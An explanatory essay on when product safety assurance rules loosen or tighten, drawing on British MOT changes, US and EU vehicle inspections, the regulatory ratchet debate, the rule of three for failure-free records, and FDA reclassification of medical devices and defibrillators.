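# When safety assurance requirements loosen and when they tighten: medical devices, vehicles, software and frontier AI

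## What it means for an assurance requirement to loosen or tighten

An assurance requirement is a rule about what evidence of safety a product's maker must produce, and who must check it, before or while people use the product. Governments set such rules for medicines, heart defibrillators, aircraft, truck brakes and some software, and have begun to set them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators often start strict with an unfamiliar product, then demand less evidence for some products and more for others as experience grows. A requirement loosens when it demands less and tightens when it demands more, though a single rule can do both at once, as the yearly car test shows.

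Britain's annual roadworthiness test is called the MOT, after the old Ministry of Transport. Once a car is three years old, its owner has to take it every year to an authorised garage, where a tester checks the brakes, tyres, lights, exhaust and other parts against a written standard. The tester grades each defect as dangerous, major or minor, and a car with any dangerous or major defect fails. The MOT is slightly unusual because the duty falls on the owner rather than the maker, but it has the same elements as the approval of a pacemaker: a product, evidence about it, someone other than the owner or maker to assess that evidence, and a pass mark.

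### Four things that can change

An assurance requirement can loosen or tighten in how much evidence is needed, who checks it, which products are covered and what standard they have to meet. The British government changed all four on 20 May 2018 and described the changes in a notice called *MOT rule changes*.

Testers began to check more of the car, including underinflated tyres, contaminated brake fluid and brake-pad warning lights, so the amount of evidence rose. The standard also rose for diesel cars with a particulate filter, which traps soot. Visible smoke of any colour from these cars became a major fault. Testers also had to hold the car to the emissions value on its manufacturer's plate or, for newer vehicles without one, to a lower default limit than before, according to *Overview of MOT changes from May 2018*, the guidance for testers.

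Coverage, by contrast, narrowed. Until that day, only vehicles built before 1960 were exempt from the test. From then on, a vehicle became exempt when it reached 40 years old, provided nobody had substantially changed it. This exempted about eighteen more years' worth of old cars at once, and it exempts another year's worth every year without a further decision. For these cars, the check also passed from the tester to the owner. The owner declares that the car qualifies for the exemption when taxing it, and no tester has to look at it.

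On the same day in 2018, the MOT test became stricter for recent diesels and stopped being required for a 1970 saloon. Whether the MOT loosened or tightened that year depends on which of the four counts you consider, and for which cars.

A change in who does the checking is the easiest of these to miss, because the written tests can stay the same. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), an economic study of approval, withdrawal and liability, gives an example from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration has since 2005 delegated the testing and certification of many aircraft elements to the industry. Even if a manufacturer's staff run the same test to the same standard, the requirement has loosened, because the person certifying the part is less independent.

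Whether a change counts as loosening or tightening also depends on what it is compared with. On 2 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed new vehicle inspection rules (Council of the EU, *Roadworthiness package*, 2026). The deal is stricter than the old law because it adds checks of automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and the components of electric and hybrid cars. Cars and vans more than four years old keep their two-yearly test, and countries may still test more often, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026). The negotiators dropped a proposal for annual tests of older cars. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called the deal the bare minimum. The headline on its response, *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal*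 (2026), could suggest a loosening because the group was comparing the deal with the law it had hoped for.

On 1 January 2025, Texas became the largest US state without yearly safety checks on noncommercial vehicles, though drivers in 17 counties still need an emissions test (Bernier, 2025, *Most Austin-area drivers will still need a vehicle inspection*). Owners of most private cars no longer have to provide evidence about their brakes, but those in the 17 counties still have to provide evidence about their exhaust.

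### Safety features, and controls after sale

Assurance requirements, which concern proof of safety, are easy to confuse with duties to fit a safety feature. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, moved to drop its requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported. That is a change to required equipment, and a regulator could make it while demanding more proof from the maker that the car will stop. Equipment requirements can also be added while other rules are simplified. In November 2026 committees of the European Parliament backed a requirement for child-presence detectors in cars and vans, within a package meant to simplify parts of the vehicle rulebook, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen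 safety* (2026). Since 2018 MOT testers have checked headlight washers on cars first used from September 2009, but only if the car has them, so the test provides assurance for a feature it does not require.

Rules that require safety features are connected to rules that require proof of safety. For example, a requirement to fit emergency braking tends to lead to a requirement to test it. But a change in the number of required features is weak evidence of whether the amount of proof required has risen or fallen.

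Timing is the other distinction that matters. Premarket review is an outside check that a product must pass before anyone may sell it. Postmarket controls are the duties and pressures that act after sale, such as incident reports, recalls, inspections and liability, the maker's exposure to lawsuits. Industries mix them very differently. Henry and colleagues compare several, three of which concern product safety:

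| Product | Approval before sale | Surveillance and withdrawal | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consumer products | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Certification, lenient | Some | Important |
| Medicines | Clinical trials | Some | Rare |

They note that a new drug takes twelve years on average from pre-clinical testing to US approval, while regulators authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. They argue that the threat of lawsuits does for aircraft much of what trials do for drugs. The MAX is an awkward example, since two crashed within five months of each other and killed 346 people. Still, they are right that a light premarket review does not by itself mean a light regime, and a regulator who cuts that review may be making the regime stricter elsewhere.

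Passing a review before sale can reduce a manufacturer's legal liability afterwards. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law suits against its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it refused to give drug makers similar protection.

A shift from premarket review to postmarket controls can reduce the total evidence about a product's safety, even when every postmarket control works as designed. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend resources either on making its product succeed or on finding out early whether it does harm, and a regulator that can investigate only once the product is on the market. Whichever side can investigate at lower cost should do so. But when the regulator's fines, bans and budget are set so that it acts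 efficiently after sale, the firm stops investigating beforehand, because it has nothing to gain from finding harm. If the regulator would have allowed the product anyway, the discovery only brings a fine. If the regulator would have banned it, the fine for a known harm is large enough to take all the profit.

### Strictness as an answer to uncertainty

The simplest explanation for why requirements change is that regulators learn. When a product is new, nobody knows how often or how badly it will fail, so it is reasonable to require strict proof of safety. As evidence reduces that uncertainty, especially field evidence (data on failures and safe use from products in ordinary service), the requirement should become less strict. This kind of loosening is evidence-based, meaning that it follows data showing that people know the product's risks and have them under control.

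Some governments explicitly treat precautionary measures as provisional. Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a serious risk before the science is complete. The European Commission wrote in February 2000 that such measures should last as long as the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, and that new data should trigger a review. Under the *General Food Law* in force in Great Britain, measures taken under scientific uncertainty are also provisional, pending further information.

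Henry and colleagues formalize the learning account with a planner who wants the best outcome for society and assigns probability *q* to a product being good. Testing costs money and moves *q* up or down. The planner abandons the product if *q* falls below a lower cutoff, approves it if *q* reaches an upper cutoff, and keeps testing in between. After approval, the planner continues to monitor the product and withdraws it if bad news lowers *q* to a third cutoff.

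In this model, experience changes the starting value of *q*, and the approval cutoff need not fall with time. If the planner approves at odds of 99 to 1 that the product is good, a wholly unfamiliar product that starts at even odds needs tests that favour safety by 99 to 1. For a new version of a familiar product, where experience already puts the odds at 9 to 1, tests that favour safety by 11 to 1 are enough. In terms of the four kinds of change, pure learning therefore loosens the evidence demanded but leaves the standard the same. If a regulator also lowers the standard, learning about risk does not explain that change.

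Evidence of harm should tighten a rule as readily as evidence of safety loosens it. Regulators cannot learn everything before approval, however. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose side effects appear only once they are under way, when stopping them has become costly. A regulator in that position cannot simply approve early and correct later, because the correction may cost more than the harm it would prevent.

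### The ratchet, and what pulls against it

The rival explanation is that rules tighten after accidents and never loosen after long periods without them. The economist Robin Hanson called this a regulation ratchet on the blog Overcoming Bias in May 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when politicians were calling for stronger drilling rules. Hanson asked when anyone had last heard someone argue that a field, such as hairdressing, had gone so long without a disaster that its rules should be weaker. Any human activity occasionally produces a big mistake, so if each mistake tightens the rules and nothing loosens them, they can only get stricter. Hanson argued that anyone who accepts this might as well make the rules much stricter today, since they will end up that way anyway, and that anyone who finds such strict rules absurd should be suspicious of each increase that leads to them.

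This rests on the idea that the right number of accidents is not zero. Bryan Caplan relayed the argument at Econlib (2010) and compared it to the economist George Stigler's remark that people who never miss a plane are spending too much time at the airport.

Hanson attributes the asymmetry to public attitudes. Another common explanation for the ratchet is how the public blames officials, which a May 2026 Econlib essay calls asymmetric accountability. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who approves a drug that harms people faces identifiable victims, headlines and perhaps a congressional hearing. A reviewer who delays a good drug for two years faces none of this, because hardly anyone can name the patients who would have lived. Similarly, airport screeners will not lose their jobs for delaying 10,000 passengers, but might for letting one attacker through. An official who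 relaxes a rule is blamed for the next accident and gets no credit for the benefits, so the rule stays. The essay argues from incentives and examples, and does not count how often agencies loosen their rules.

Regulators can also be too cautious without fearing for their careers. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the regulator cares more about consumers than about firms' profits, as many agencies' legal mandates require, and that alone leads to too many investigations and too many bans without proof of harm. This explains why rules might be too strict at a given time, but not why they should keep getting stricter, which is the distinctive claim of the ratchet theory.

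*Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a reply to Hanson on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, accepts his logic but objects that in practice rules often weaken. Industries lobby to loosen them, as in finance over several decades. Administrations enforce them less strictly. Technology also changes while the rules stay the same, so they cover less of what people do. The legal scholar John Coffee developed the point about lobbying into a theory. Banks usually win because they are few and well organised, while investors are numerous and badly organised. A crash briefly reverses this, because politicians can then build a following by siding with investors. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, called the result a "Regulatory Sine Curve": after a reform passes, implementation is hesitant, enforcement is weak and the inconvenient parts are finally repealed. Coffee (2018)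 found that the US had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012.

That is one industry, and perhaps a favourable one for the theory. Coffee argues that no group naturally campaigns for protection against a general financial collapse. Patients with faulty pacemakers, by contrast, have lawyers to represent them.

New Hampshire's legislature voted in 2025 to end the state's car inspections. Republican lawmakers cited public support and went ahead even though the head of the state's environment department had warned that also ending emissions tests could bring lawsuits and federal enforcement. The programme effectively ended in January 2026, when state police stopped enforcing expired stickers, and in August the federal Environmental Protection Agency proposed to exempt the state from emissions testing (DeWitt, 2026, *At Zeldin Visit, New Hampshire Republicans Celebrate End of Vehicle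 Inspections*). This looks like pressure-driven loosening, in which cost, competition, politics or a shortage of reviewers leads to weaker requirements without new safety data.

Hanson and the critics disagree less than it seems. In an addendum to the original post, Hanson conceded that regulation does sometimes get weaker and that other biases may offset this bias. The claim was only that people rarely accept a lack of disasters as a reason to relax rules. Coffee's curve falls in the years without disasters. So the ratchet can correctly describe how people reason and still be wrong about how strict rules become, because rules may well weaken in those years even though hardly anyone cites the lack of disasters as a reason.

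Whether a requirement loosens or tightens is poor evidence of why it changed. A rule may loosen after ten safe years because the regulator studied those years or because the industry hired better lobbyists. To tell which, one has to find out whether the data came before the decision and whether the decision depended on them. Accusations of lobbying deserve the same scrutiny. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, notes that people who allege that an industry has captured its regulator seldom try to establish it rigorously. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled a regulator whose decision on a single product can reflect both learning and political pressure, which varies from case to case, and asked whether larger firms might get favourable treatment from an agency that nobody had captured.

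### How much a clean record proves

Both accounts turn on what a quiet period is worth as evidence, and for the simplest case there is an exact answer. Suppose each use of a product fails with probability *p*, independently of every other use. One use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a spotless record, and draw the line where such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

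(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after *n* independent trials with no failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. The rule gives a limit of 10% for 30 patients, close to the exact 9.5%, but 30% for 10 patients, where the exact limit is 26%.

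With 3,000 failure-free uses the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. With 300,000 it is 1 in 100,000. If people use the product ten million times a year, the shorter record is consistent with up to 10,000 failures a year and the longer one with up to 100. Whether 100 is tolerable depends on whether a failure means a frozen screen or a death. Lowering the bound by a factor of a hundred takes a hundred times as many failure-free uses. A large clinical trial can supply 3,000, but a regulator usually has to wait for field evidence to get 300,000, which is one reason evidence-based loosening tends to come years after the first sale. For some products, such as aircraft control software, the tolerable failure rate is too low for any feasible test to demonstrate.

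People tend to infer more from zero observed events than the data support. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) state the rule in terms of future patients. If *n* patients show no adverse reaction, three reactions among the next *n* would still be quite possible. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical screening, applied the rule to 13,000 results without a false positive. That record was consistent with a positive result having anywhere from a 1.7% to a 100% chance of being right.

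The same arithmetic gives a rough test for a ratchet. One failure in *n* uses raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a product with one failure in 3,000 uses needs roughly 1,700 more uses without a failure to get back to 1 in 1,000. A regulator who tightens after the failure and gives no credit for those 1,700 uses is behaving as Hanson describes. But years without a failure can be much weaker evidence than they seem. If the feared disaster would strike a whole industry at once, each year is a single trial, and thirty years without one show only that the yearly chance is below about 1 in 10.

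All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the product and its conditions of use stay the same, and real products often break these assumptions. If 300,000 uses come from 300 machines, and whether a machine fails depends on how the factory built it, then the sample is 300 and the bound is 1 machine in 100. A redesign can invalidate some or all of a product's record, and so can a change in the conditions of use. New Hampshire's accident figures from before 2026, for example, describe cars that had to pass an inspection, so they are a doubtful guide to cars that don't have to.

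Finally, somebody has to notice the failures and report them. If only a fraction *d* of failures reach the regulator, a record of *n* uses with no reports puts an upper bound of 3/(*dn*) on the failure rate. When one failure in ten is reported, 300,000 uses without a report therefore give the same bound as 30,000 would if every failure were reported. For an injury that takes ten years to appear, *d* is close to zero for the first nine years, however many people use the product.

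## American medical devices moved to a lower risk class, and defibrillators held in the highest

American medical device law includes a procedure for loosening requirements, so it is a good place to look for loosening that follows evidence. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sort every type of device into one of three classes, with more proof of safety required in the higher ones, and allow the FDA to move a type when new information about it appears. The FDA has used this power to ease the rules for soft contact lenses and spinal screws. But when it considered the same legal question for automated external defibrillators, the machines in public buildings that shock a failing heart back into rhythm, it tightened the requirements.

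### Three classes and two routes to market

Class I contains the simplest devices, such as adhesive bandages and stethoscopes. Their makers must follow "general controls", the basic rules on registration, labelling and record-keeping that apply to almost every device. Class II devices, such as electric wheelchairs, also need "special controls" written for the particular type, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is for riskier devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, when the FDA cannot be confident that those controls are enough. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), an economic study of what happened when the FDA moved devices to a lower class, reports that about 2% of the FDA's product codes are in Class III, 56% in Class II and 41% in Class I.

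The class largely determines the route to market. About nine in ten Class I product codes need no review before sale. Most Class II devices go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the statute, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or different technology that raises no new safety questions. Because a 510(k) relies on this comparison, it can give no more assurance of safety than there is for the older device. Premarket approval, the usual route for Class III, requires the maker to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, generally with clinical trials.

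Rogers relies on a 2010 survey of 204 firms, in which dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval. The firms reported their own costs and most were at an early stage, so the figures may be high for the industry as a whole. The FDA's review time differs even more. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the average at 20 hours for a 510(k) and 1,200 for a premarket approval.

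FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that a new type of device with no equivalent on the market before 28 May 1976 goes into Class III automatically, "regardless of the risk" it poses. Since 1997, the maker of a novel device with low or moderate risk has been able to ask for Class I or II from the start through the De Novo route.

The FDA put some device types already on sale in 1976 in Class III, the highest risk class, but let them reach the market through 510(k), the review meant for the middle class. It intended either to move them to a lower class later or to require premarket approval. This interim arrangement lasted more than thirty years for some types. In 2009 the FDA started a programme to settle the remaining cases.

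A device belongs in Class III if the FDA lacks enough information to determine that general and special controls would give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and if the device also supports life, is of substantial importance to health or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. To move a device to a lower class, the FDA therefore has to conclude from new information that these controls are enough. It must first publish a proposal, consult a panel of experts and consider public comments. The regulations accept reports of significant human experience with a marketed device as evidence.

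Under this test, a lack of evidence counts against a device, as expected if requirements are strict because of uncertainty. But the law doesn't specify a maximum failure rate or how much evidence is enough, so two devices with equally long records can be placed in different classes.

### What happened to the devices that moved down

Rogers compiled every reclassification from 1980 to 2015 and studied two kinds of move. The FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. A much larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998, and their makers no longer had to file a 510(k). Rogers left 17 other moves from Class III to Class II out of the main analysis because manufacturers had petitioned for them, and a firm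 may petition when it has a new product ready. Patents for those device types did jump in the year of the announcement.

Medical patents and injury reports were both rising anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Rogers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar devices that kept their risk class from the change in a reclassified device. Suppose injury reports about a reclassified device rise from 1 a year to 4, while reports about its comparison devices rise from 1 to 6. The estimated effect is 3 − 5 = −2 reports a year, even though reports about the reclassified device went up.

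The study's version of this method is "stacked". Each reclassified device type *r* gets its own small dataset containing that type and its comparison devices. Rogers then puts all the datasets together and estimates

*Y* = (device effect) + (year effect) + *β* × (1 after reclassification, otherwise 0) + error

where *Y* is an outcome such as patents per year, and the device and year effects are separate for each dataset. The number of interest is *β*, the average effect of moving down. Stacking prevents a device that moved in 1994 from serving as a supposedly unaffected comparison for one that moved in 2002, which would distort the average if effects build up over time.

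The result also depends on which devices serve as comparisons, so Rogers tried three sets. The preferred set matches each reclassified type with the two never-reclassified types whose record over the previous five years was most similar. The second uses devices for similar ailments, comparing daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear ones, for example. The third uses devices that the FDA reclassified only later. Before reclassification, the reclassified and comparison devices had followed similar trends in patents, device submissions and new entrants.

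The table gives Rogers's main estimates with the matched comparisons. All figures are per device type per year, and a dagger marks changes that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4† |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
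| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| Hospitalisations reported | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Life-threatening events reported | 0.07 | +0.67† | 0.07 | −0.65† |
| Deaths reported | 0.08 | +0.89† | 0.21 | −0.43† |

Innovation clearly increased after device types moved from Class III to Class II. Submissions of new devices roughly quadrupled. Before the move, a typical device type attracted a firm with no earlier FDA submissions about once every 14 years, and afterwards about once every two. Later patents in these fields also drew more citations. Submissions rose most among firms with the least experience of FDA review, by about 850%, compared with about 50% among the most experienced. Premarket approval had evidently kept out many products, though these figures don't show whether they were good or bad.

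For moves from class II to class I, the rise in patents is smaller and depends on the comparison group, but prices fell. Using insurance claims, Rogers reports a 32% drop in the price of outpatient procedures that rely on the devices. The estimate is in logarithms, so the actual fall is nearer 27%. It covers only 15 device types, and it shrank by more than half when human coders rather than a language model linked devices to procedures. Prices did not clearly change after moves from class III to class II, but only three of those twelve device types could be linked to claims.

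The study's abstract says that severe adverse events do not increase, but the tables are less reassuring for moves from class III to class II. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type with all three comparison groups. The rise is statistically significant with the matched group, and with all three under an alternative estimator. Deaths also rose, but less clearly. When Rogers excluded device types that never had a report of the kind in question, the increases in deaths and life-threatening events became significant with the matched group. Rogers acknowledges an "economically meaningful" rise in hospitalisations. The study's cost-benefit table also includes about one extra death a year for each device type moved from III to II, with a margin of error that includes zero. It values that at $10.8 million, against $32 million a year from patented innovation.

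The evidence on moves from class III to class II doesn't show whether the devices became more dangerous to use. The counts come from MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about device problems, and they don't adjust for how many people use a device. Many more products were on sale, so more patients were probably receiving them, and the risk per patient could have stayed the same or fallen. Too few of these devices appear in the claims data for Rogers to check this.

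After moves from Class II to Class I, serious events fell relative to the comparison devices, by 61% to 71% for hospitalisations. The relative fall of 1.77 a year came from reports rising much more for the comparison devices, since the moved devices had only 0.14 events a year to begin with. Manufacturers' reports entered MAUDE in 1996, the same year as the first large group of moves, and reporting rose everywhere. Rogers checked whether this could have produced the result and found the same relative fall in reports from people other than manufacturers, and in events per procedure for the 15 device types where that could be calculated. Recalls also fell by roughly half relative to the comparison devices, starting about seven years after the moves.

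### Why less review might make a device safer

Rogers's main explanation for the improvement is lawsuits. In the early 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defend itself against an injury claim by citing its FDA clearance. The maker of a device moved to Class I no longer had that defense, so it had more to lose from an unsafe product. This should matter most for large firms. The threat of a very large award adds little to a small firm's incentives, because the firm can go bankrupt rather than pay more than it owns.

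The safety gains came mainly from larger firms, which also became much more likely to file patents that mention safety. For comparison, Rogers looked at 2015, when the FDA exempted more than 200 further types of Class II device from 510(k). Most of these devices already had no special protection from lawsuits, so the exemption did not increase their makers' liability. Neither serious events nor recalls changed noticeably.

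The liability explanation fits the 2015 result well, but the timing of the earlier moves is a problem for it. *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the protection for Class II devices in 1996, so makers whose devices moved in 1998 had already lost much of it, and would have lost it even if their devices had stayed in Class II. It is less clear, then, that the 1998 moves exposed anyone to many more lawsuits.

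The other explanation is the device's age, which is a version of the learning account. After a device has been on the market for decades, its common failures are familiar and engineers have written standards to prevent them, so a premarket test reveals less. To test this explanation, Rogers estimated the effect of reclassification separately for each device type and compared it with the number of years since the type first appeared. Rogers measured safety as the share of serious events among all reports, so that greater use alone would not make a device look worse.

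For moves from class III to class II, the fitted line crosses zero at about 30 years, so the serious share tended to rise after the move for devices younger than that and fall for older ones. For moves from class II to class I, the corresponding age is about 63 years.

These thresholds are much less certain than they sound. The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, some of which moved after petitions from industry, and the slope behind the 63-year figure is significant only at the 10% level. Rogers also used a language model to find many of the introduction dates, and the model's dates correlated at 0.76 with those Rogers looked up by hand. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact ages are too uncertain to base decisions on.

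### How far the result carries

The FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II when it judged that special controls would be enough, and it chose Class II devices for release partly by their injury record. For the 1996 moves, FDA staff scored each type on deaths and injuries, weighed against its benefits and how widely people used it, and released types below a cutoff. The 1998 criteria included no reported deaths in previous years and well-understood characteristics. Because the FDA did not choose devices at random, Rogers describes the results as effects on the lower-risk devices within each class. The sample contains no life-sustaining devices.

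In an earlier, bolder version of the study from 2023, Rogers pointed out that, among the devices moved to Class I, those the FDA considered riskiest showed the largest falls in adverse events. If that relationship held for the roughly 2,500 device types then in Class II, the benefits forgone each year could reach $55 billion. But the FDA had been willing to move even the riskiest devices in the first group to Class I, so the trend in that group is weak evidence about devices the agency had reviewed and kept in Class II.

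Selection could also have inflated the safety gains. The matched comparison devices had as few reports as the reclassified ones over the previous five years, but the FDA never moved them. Some may have had few reports only by luck. Their reports would then tend to rise afterwards, making the reclassified devices look safer by comparison even if they hadn't changed. The comparison with devices that the FDA released later, in 2019, should be less affected, because the FDA chose them by the same criteria. It also shows falls, but only the fall in life-threatening events is significant at the 5% level.

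The motives behind these decisions were also mixed. The FDA said it made the 1996 moves to free its reviewers for higher-risk submissions, so pressure explains why it loosened requirements that year. But it used injury data to choose which devices to move, and that evidence largely explains why hospital beds were on the list.

A device that moves down a class may also still face substantial requirements. A device that goes from class III to class II still needs a 510(k), and the FDA usually writes special controls for it as part of the move, turning what people have learned about the device into specific requirements. Rogers's results for these devices are about replacing one kind of proof with another, so they don't show what would happen if the FDA dropped premarket approval and put nothing in its place.

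### Decades to move down

Rogers estimates that over 80% of Class III device types are more than 30 years old. Some may still be there because they are too dangerous to move to a lower class. But the histories of contact lenses and cervical screws show that a device can also stay in Class III long after the evidence for moving it has accumulated.

Lobbying can evidently keep a requirement strict as well as weaken it. Contact lens makers petitioned the FDA to move rigid gas-permeable lenses to a lower risk class. The agency proposed the change but withdrew the proposal in December 1983. The loudest opponents were companies that already had premarket approval for their own lenses and would have faced new competitors. A federal appeals court upheld the withdrawal in 1985, but remarked that the FDA acted on classification "at a pace fairly described as glacial".

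Soft lenses were hard to reclassify because the evidence that daily-wear lenses were safe was in manufacturers' own approval applications and not publicly available. According to Rogers, the FDA announced the change in 1994, about ten years after deciding on it internally. The change covered only daily-wear lenses, and extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III.

Cervical screws took even longer to move to a lower class. Surgeons drive these screws into the vertebrae of the neck and connect them with rods or plates to hold the spine still while bone fuses. *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws* (Sussman, Albayar and colleagues, 2024) traces their history from 1984, when the FDA first considered similar screws for the lower back. The agency placed those in Class III because a misplaced or broken screw could damage the spinal cord.

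Surgeons used the screws anyway, which they could do because American doctors may use a device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed. By 1992 the FDA acknowledged that screws of this kind had become standard care, and the next year it asked for all available data. Manufacturers and surgeons' societies then organised a nationwide study of past patients. In 1998 the FDA moved the screws to Class II for several conditions of the middle and lower spine, but left out the neck, citing insufficient evidence.

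The next two decades were spent mostly on procedure. In 2001 the FDA corrected its 1998 rule because surgeons had used neck screws before 1976, which put the screws in a different legal category. In 2009 it asked for information on old Class III devices but deferred the neck screws because no expert panel had discussed them. Manufacturers petitioned in 2010, and the FDA told them to file a separate petition, which they did in 2011. A panel favoured Class II in September 2012. The FDA published a proposal in March 2016, supported by a review of studies up to July 2012, and issued the final rule in April 2019.

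So more than six years passed between the panel's advice and the rule, and for at least the first half of that time the FDA's case did not depend on any newer studies. Sussman and colleagues, most of whom work in neurosurgery, attribute the overall delay to lawsuits and poor data. They also argue that the FDA has "no direct interest in down classifying devices" because its main job is to keep patients safe, and that these screws would not have been reclassified without doctors' persistence. Their argument is close to the regulatory ratchet's account of cautious officials. But they also think the FDA was right to be careful, since for many years the available studies did not show how the screws would perform across the full range of patients.

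The evidence that eventually led the FDA to loosen the rule came largely from uses it had not approved. If surgeons had waited for approval, the FDA would have had far less field evidence to consider. In the meantime, the strict class did little to stop the operations, but it kept companies from marketing the screws for the neck, gave insurers a reason to refuse payment and exposed surgeons to lawsuits.

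Reclassification is slow, and it usually moves devices to a lower risk class. Of the 16 device types the FDA reclassified between 2013 and 2016, only two, tanning lamps and a surgical mesh for pelvic repair, moved to a higher class. This is evidence against the idea that rules only ever tighten. But the count leaves out devices that stay in the same class while the FDA asks their makers for more, as happened with defibrillators.

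### The same test, and the opposite answer

An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses a patient's heart rhythm through pads on the chest. If it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, it either delivers the shock or tells the user to press a button. Someone with no medical training can use one. RAPS, a regulatory affairs society, explained that AEDs belong to a type on sale before 1976, and that the FDA had put them in Class III as a precaution, but makers had been bringing them to market through 510(k). AEDs were among the devices whose class the 2009 programme had to settle.

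In January 2011 the FDA's panel on circulatory devices recommended keeping AEDs in Class III and requiring premarket approval. The panel noted that AEDs are lifesaving devices and cited reports and recalls as signs that they needed more oversight. From January 2005 to September 2014 the FDA received about 72,000 reports of AED failures, or about 20 a day, and manufacturers carried out 111 recalls affecting more than 2 million machines, according to DAIC (2015), a cardiology trade publication. The FDA proposed the requirement in March 2013 and issued the final order in January 2015. It published the order in the Federal Register as *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015), with replies to 66 public comments.

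Several commenters criticized the report figures. The FDA had not compared the number of reports with the number of AEDs in use, so nobody could calculate a failure rate. One analysis found no statistically significant increase in the rate of reports between 2007 and 2011. Two comments added that most of the reports came from self-tests. An AED regularly checks its own battery and circuits, and when it finds a fault, the maker may have to report a malfunction even though no patient was involved. On this view, many of the 72,000 reports showed that the self-tests were working.

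The FDA agreed that it usually doesn't know how many devices are in circulation, and that many self-test failures do not indicate poor quality. But it said it had read the reports and recalls for signs of problems in design and manufacturing, which it found, and had never tried to estimate a failure rate. Since the panel met, makers had carried out more than 40 further recalls, again affecting over 2 million machines. The most common causes were poor control of design, purchasing and the checks on parts from suppliers. A self-test failure could also be serious if the same fault might stop the machine from working when someone needed it.

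A count of reports with no denominator cannot show how often AEDs fail. This is still a reasonable way to use the data, because investigating a recall can show why the devices failed, and the same few causes kept coming up.

Commenters argued that special controls under 510(k) could do the same job as premarket approval, since AED makers already had to follow the FDA's rules on manufacturing quality and the FDA could inspect their factories before clearance. In its Federal Register order, the FDA replied that its powers under 510(k) were limited in two ways.

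The first limit is that a 510(k) application does not have to describe how the maker will manufacture the device, so the FDA does not generally inspect the factory before clearing it. Even if the FDA knows that a factory breaks the manufacturing rules, it cannot refuse clearance on that ground unless the violation is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. An application for premarket approval, by contrast, must fully describe the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls, and the FDA can refuse approval if they are inadequate.

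The other limit concerns changes to a device after it goes on sale. Under 510(k), a maker needs a new clearance only if a change could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness. Under premarket approval, it must notify the FDA of any change that affects them. The FDA said that many of the changes that led to AED recalls fell below the 510(k) threshold, so the makers did not have to report them. If they had reported the changes beforehand, some recalls might not have been necessary.

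One commenter disputed that last point, arguing that many component recalls came from hidden defects in parts bought from suppliers, which no extra paperwork would have caught. The FDA admitted that premarket approval might not eliminate recalls but saw such failures as another reason to review changes of parts more closely. It did not estimate how many recalls the stricter process would have prevented, which is probably the weakest part of its case.

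The order gave the FDA much more say over how companies build and modify AEDs, but left the standard for a working AED roughly where it was. The FDA expected many makers to have enough clinical evidence already, and it did not expect the clinical evidence needed for major innovations to change much. It also acknowledged an oddity in how the order treated hospital defibrillators with both a manual and an automatic mode. Such a machine would need premarket approval with the automatic mode but only a 510(k) without it, even if the hardware were identical. The agency said the performance data would be nearly the same in both cases, and that the difference was how much information about design and manufacturing the maker had to submit.

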